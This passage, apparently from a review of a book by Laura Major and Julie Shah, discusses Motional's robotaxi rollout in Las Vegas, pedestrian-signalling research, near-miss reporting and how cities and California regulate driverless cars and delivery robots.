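This has held up well for the industry as a whole. In 2021, Waymo was already running driverless taxis in part of Phoenix, though only in good weather. By December 2026, with about four of Major's ten years left, it operated in 15 US cities, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). But most commercial services remain in the warm, sunny South and West, and Waymo has warned that severe weather could force it to suspend operations in colder cities such as Denver.

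Major's own company, Motional, took longer. When it first offered rides through Uber in Las Vegas in 2022, with a human operator in each car, it aimed to remove the operator in 2023. Instead it paused its commercial service in 2024. Major told Tech Brew (*Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road*) that Motional had a safe driverless system but couldn't afford to extend it around the world, so it stopped to rebuild the system with newer AI. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) adds that Aptiv, one of Motional's founders, had withdrawn its funding, and that Motional cut about 40% of its staff. Both accounts can be true, since investors have little reason to keep funding a car that needs expensive new engineering for each city.

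The rebuilt system uses large driving models, which learn much of the driving task from recorded data and are gradually replacing a collection of specialised programs. Major told Tech Brew that if the next city has different traffic lights, engineers no longer have to redevelop that part of the system. Instead, they collect some local data and train the model on it. According to Hyundai Motor Group's *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional*, Motional combines these models with established safety backstops and expects to need less development work specific to each new city.

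Motional began offering supervised rides on Uber on 13 March 2026. By then it had given more than 130,000 public rides, according to *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026). On 2 December it began carrying Uber customers with nobody behind the wheel, three years after its original target. The driverless service is too new to have a safety record.

Motional has therefore adapted its car to existing streets much more than it has changed the streets. Major's forecast relied on supporting infrastructure, but her present strategy is to train a car that can handle whatever traffic lights it finds.

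The company has also chosen carefully where to operate. Las Vegas has warm weather, a grid of wide roads, and marked pick-up zones outside its hotels and casinos. Visitors want rides at all hours, which helps pay for an expensive car. Pittsburgh, which Motional named in January 2026 as its next city, would be a harder test of the new approach because it has narrow, winding streets and tunnels, and cars and pedestrians mix more. By December, Major was declining to say which cities would come next.

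Curb ramps and backup power for traffic signals are safer investments for a city than equipment that only today's robotaxis need, because people will use the ramps and signals regardless of what robots can do.

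## Setting common behaviour, standards and regulation

Besides ramps and batteries, robots need rules of behaviour, such as who waits when a robot and a pedestrian meet on a narrow pavement. These rules usually start as conventions, which people follow because they expect others to. An industry may write a convention into a standard, a city may make the standard a condition of a permit, and a legislature may turn it into law. Each step makes the rule easier to enforce but harder to correct.

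### Observable, predictable, directable

In Greater Than Code's podcast interview *Robots As "Social Entities" with Laura Major*, Major discussed a robot's need to be observable, predictable and directable among strangers. Engineers have long used these terms for machines that work in teams with people.

A robot is observable when people nearby can tell what it is doing and what it has detected, as when a pedestrian at the kerb sees a car slowing for her. It is predictable when they can tell what it will do next. If a delivery robot always pulls in towards the buildings, someone pushing a pram knows to keep to the kerb side. It is directable when a person can change what it does, as when a police officer waves a robotaxi away from a fire and it turns round.

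Passengers get more information about what a self-driving car is doing than pedestrians, who have only its movements and sounds to go by. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), a tablet in its cars shows passengers the planned route and what the car perceives around it, and passengers in driverless cars can contact remote support staff.

Predictability also depends on the robot's behaviour staying the same. Major told MINDWORKS that a system that keeps learning in use can change while people are working with it and make collaboration harder. An ordinary software update could have the same effect on a street, because it can change overnight how a whole fleet brakes without anyone telling pedestrians.

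### Motional's experiment with braking

Motional's work on earlier braking and louder brakes is part of what it calls "expressive robotics", designing a robot's behaviour so that onlookers can tell what it is about to do. Robots don't behave this way by default. Motional's *Building Pedestrian Trust in Driverless Vehicles* (2021) explains that a car programmed to save time may brake over a shorter distance than a human driver would, while one programmed to save fuel may seem oddly slow.

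The company tested the idea on 53 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets. Each stood at a four-way junction with no marked crossing, watched a white van approach, and pressed a trigger when it seemed safe to cross. *nuReality* (2022) describes the scenes. In the baseline, the van slowed as human drivers do at a stop sign. In one variation it began braking 10 metres earlier and its peak deceleration was 10% greater, and in another it stopped 5 metres farther from the pedestrian. Other scenes added exaggerated brake noise, a one-inch dip of the van's nose or a bar of cyan lights. In two scenes the van appeared to slow and then drove straight through.

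At 40 kilometres an hour a car covers 10 metres in about 0.9 seconds, so the early braking gave pedestrians roughly that much extra notice. Choi, in *Exaggerated Behavior may Help Make Autonomous Cars Safer for Pedestrians*, reports that volunteers decided sooner when the van eased into its stop or stopped farther away. Stopping farther away also made them feel safer and surer of what the van would do. Choi mentions no comparable gain from the amplified brakes, although Motional's *Introducing nuReality* says that expressive behaviour in general, including lights and sounds, makes it clearer what a car will do.

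The volunteers reacted much the same whether or not the van had a driver, and a few never noticed that the seat was empty. But the simulated driver stared straight ahead and did not move, so the experiment could not measure what pedestrians lose when there is nobody to nod or wave them across. It also involved one vehicle at one junction, and nobody could be hurt.

Clear signals can mislead people too. Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, put 30 people in a similar simulation and gave some of the approaching vehicles an external display. The participants could already tell from a vehicle's deceleration whether it was yielding. But when they saw a familiar display, they were more likely to cross whether or not the vehicle was going to yield, and collisions became more frequent. They grew more cautious over repeated trials, but a pedestrian on a real road could be hit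 before learning to be careful.

This favours Motional's preference for braking over lamps. A car has to slow down to stop, whereas a light can shine on a car that isn't going to stop. But early braking will only help if pedestrians can rely on it from every company. If one firm's cars brake early for people and another's brake early for speed humps, pedestrians can infer little from early braking, so the companies would need to agree on a standard.

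### Sharing near misses

In her Greater Than Code interview, Major also discussed what the programme's notes call "Safety Transcending Competition", the principle that companies should cooperate on safety even while they compete for customers. Her model is again aviation, where people learn from near misses as well as accidents. She told MINDWORKS that crews report incidents themselves and that the reports can lead to better automation or procedures.

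An accident in 1974 shows why companies have to share those reports with each other. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the government started a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

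The rules for driverless cars are stricter but narrower. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will also collect data on hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

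Hard braking is a reasonable stand-in for a near miss, and the car records it automatically, so nobody has to report it. But a car that never detects a pedestrian will not brake for him, so the most alarming near misses may not appear in this data. The pedestrian would know, so a reporting system for streets needs to take reports from bystanders, which aviation's hardly has to do. It also matters who receives the reports. Pilots report to NASA, which cannot suspend their licences, but the DMV can restrict a company's permit, so companies have a reason to tell it no more than the rules require.

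Motional has an internal version of the aviation reporting system. Employees can report concerns anonymously and without punishment, and a "Red Button" report can lead managers to ground the fleet. The company also replays events from the road to see how new software would have handled them. A rival with different sensors could not simply replay Motional's recordings, but it could rebuild the same situation in its own simulator. Unless companies share events in some such way, Motional's lessons will stay inside the company, as United's did in 1974.

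Motional published the virtual-reality scenes from its pedestrian study, and it says more than 12,000 researchers had already downloaded a set of driving data it had released earlier. Releasing test scenes is easier for a company than releasing a list of its own mistakes, because an injured person's lawyer might use the list in court.

Motional would benefit commercially from the sharing that Major supports on principle. It had driven about 2 million autonomous miles when it published its 2026 self-assessment, while Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by the middle of 2025. A common pool of near-miss data would therefore give Motional far more than it contributed. A rival's crash could also hurt every operator, since regulators may respond by restricting them all. Airlines had similar motives for sharing, and passengers still benefited.

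### From a draft standard to a permit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 4448, a series of standards for sidewalk robots. In summer 2026, Issues in Science and Technology described the series as still a draft, covering how robots behave, how they communicate with pedestrians and how operators report incidents. The magazine also mentioned draft rules under which robots would stand aside for people and keep a "shy distance" from them.

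Both rules are sensible, but a pavement can be too narrow for either. Suppose the standard set the shy distance at half a metre. A delivery robot 55 centimetres wide and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide would need 1.75 metres to pass each other. On a pavement 1.2 metres wide, a robot that stood aside against the wall would leave only 65 centimetres, too little for the wheelchair. A useful standard would have to require the robot to back up to a wider spot, or keep it off such pavements.

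ISO standards have no direct legal force in the United States, though federal workplace-safety guidance already draws on ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. A city could enforce ISO 4448 by writing its provisions into the permits that robot companies need to operate, so that a company that broke them could lose its permit. The city would still need to specify which edition applies and who tests the robots. Many of the people who write technical standards come from companies, so officials should check whether a draft is strict enough before they copy it.

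Cities have regulated robots without waiting for ISO standards. In December 2017 San Francisco limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine, confined them largely to industrial areas and required a person to stay close by. MIT News comments that these limits improved safety, "potentially at the expense of innovation", but gives no example of lost innovation, and companies could test elsewhere. The clearer drawback was that the city could learn little from nine escorted robots about how hundreds of unescorted ones would behave.

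Los Angeles chose detailed permits instead. Its rules limit speed and weight and require accessible signage and data sharing, much as its rules for scooters and street vendors already do. Toronto's council banned sidewalk robots in 2021 after its accessibility committee warned of the danger to people with limited mobility or sight. A ban protects pedestrians from robots completely, but it also prevents deliveries that could help people who cannot easily leave home.

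Robots can meet opposition when they arrive before a city has won over its pedestrians, as happened in Chicago. Coco and Serve Robotics began testing food-delivery robots there in the past few years. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme. Issues in Science and Technology reports that over a quarter of them also submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and pushchairs. In February, an alderman in one of the 14 pilot neighbourhoods had said he would block further expansion there.

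The petition signers' reports provide a kind of evidence that hard-braking data does not. But the signers are not a random sample, and nobody can calculate an accident rate from their reports without knowing how many trips the robots made. Chicago would have learned more if it had required the companies to publish their trips and incidents from the first day and had given residents one place to report problems.

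Rules written early may not suit later robots. A weight cap written for a robot the size of a picnic box may exclude a heavier, safer one, and officials can't foresee every way a robot will fail. But bystanders never agreed to take part in the trial, and, as with cars, rules are harder to write once companies with large fleets have a stake in them. Cities can avoid much of the risk of acting early by issuing permits for small deployments that expire after a year or so, and publishing the results before renewing them. They gain little by delaying basic rules such as keeping curb ramps clear, because no future robot design will justify blocking one.

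### How far existing law goes

Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews argue in Issues in Science and Technology that cities already have most of the legal tools they need. They suggest that officials ask what kind of space a robot occupies, what interactions it creates and what infrastructure it depends on, then look for an existing rule that fits. Disability law applies to pavements whether the obstruction is a robot or a café table. A city that issues permits for food carts can issue them for delivery robots, and can require incident reports, accessibility audits and disclosure of how many remote staff the operator employs. Moe and Andrews also recommend a public register of authorised robots and a single city contact for incidents.

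This is practical advice, especially for a city without the money or authority to write a robot code. But Moe and Andrews themselves identify two gaps. Right-of-way law assumes a person is in control, so it does not settle how a robot should yield, and road law has no framework for hundreds of vehicles failing together. State law may also limit what cities can do. Pennsylvania, for example, passed a law in 2020 that treats delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them travel at up to 12 miles an hour on pavements, several times walking speed.

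Existing law also partly addresses Thomas Arnold's objection, in his review for AI and Faith, that the book has too little on the ethics of collecting training data. Major and Shah write that it takes a village to raise a robot, and Arnold asks which villagers will do the training and with what support. He is referring to the poorly treated workers who prepare data for machine learning, but passers-by also contribute data when a robot films them.

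The objection is strong because robots can learn local behaviour only if someone records it. Motional uploads all trip data after each mission and publishes a privacy policy for "vehicle users", a term that would not ordinarily include a pedestrian filmed by the car's cameras. Chicago residents have raised the same worry about the "massive and growing" data set that delivery robots are compiling.

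Moe and Andrews suggest that permits should limit the data operators may keep about people their robots pass, and cite laws on biometric data and police body cameras as precedents. Such limits can conflict with safety reporting, since the video needed to investigate a near miss also shows the person who was nearly hit. A permit could let operators keep that video for the investigation but require them to delete routine footage within days.

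### Who checks a driverless car

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but do not include a driving test for software. For driving software, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions.

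Motional's 2026 self-assessment describes its procedures thoroughly, including the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk in the places and conditions where it will operate. The company tests each major software release in the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. A Safety Review Board of leaders from across Motional then approves the safety case, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and authorises deployment, so the company that needs the launch also decides whether the evidence for it is good enough.

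The document contains much less about results. Motional reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an incident in which its car was at fault. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary collisions, although the miles span several generations of the car. It is almost no evidence about fatal crashes, because American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so even a much more dangerous car could drive 2 million miles without killing anyone.

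California no longer takes a company's word for this. Under rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas before it gets a permit. The DMV evaluates the argument in the safety case and can bring in outside experts. A car or other light vehicle must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Those 100,000 miles are a tiny fraction of the distance needed to measure the risk of a fatal crash, so the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case to judge that risk.

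An outside reviewer can ask for tests that the company did not think of or would rather not run. The reviewer can also be wrong or rely too heavily on the company's engineers to explain the system, and Covington points out that the rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined. Still, an official who has to sign a permit has less to gain from a quick launch than a board of company leaders does. California's rules do not apply to Motional's robotaxi service in Nevada, but Major could show that she puts safety above competition by submitting the service's safety case to independent reviewers and publishing their findings.

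The California rules also make some of Major's conventions mandatory. Cars must display a visual indicator when they are driving themselves, which makes them more observable. They are also more directable because local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must then order its cars out within two minutes. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and since 1 July police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

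Some of these rules may not last. Covington notes that the required indicator may intrude on vehicle design, which is a federal matter, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate the rules. The Teamsters union is suing over the rules allowing driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

The DMV has already shown that it will act before anyone is hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", effective 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV said such incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective measures. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately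 slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. In aviation, that would be a reason to study them, and the repeated incursions gave the DMV a good reason to intervene.

A city may be able to cope with a small fleet of a permitted model of car but not a large one. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, have both argued that robotaxi companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Suppose a company employs one remote assistant for every 40 cars and each request takes a minute. If all the cars need help at once, the last one waits 40 minutes, whether the company has 40 cars or 4,000. But 40 stalled cars would block a few streets, while 4,000 could paralyse a city centre.

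California's DMV can cap a fleet when public safety requires it, but a growth permit would make a company prove before expanding that it could handle a mass failure. Cummings also wants federal training and certification standards for remote staff. Growth permits would affect Waymo long before Motional, so Motional, Major's company, could support them with little immediate effect on its own business. The permits might later protect companies that had already grown, unless regulators applied the same test to every company.

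IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a California law that also lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Companies must also provide stronger operator support from 2028. The 40-minute ambulance delay during San Francisco's blackout would have exceeded the 30-minute limit. A shorter delay, such as a fire engine losing 25 minutes, would not lead to this fine, but the DMV could still act against the company's permit.
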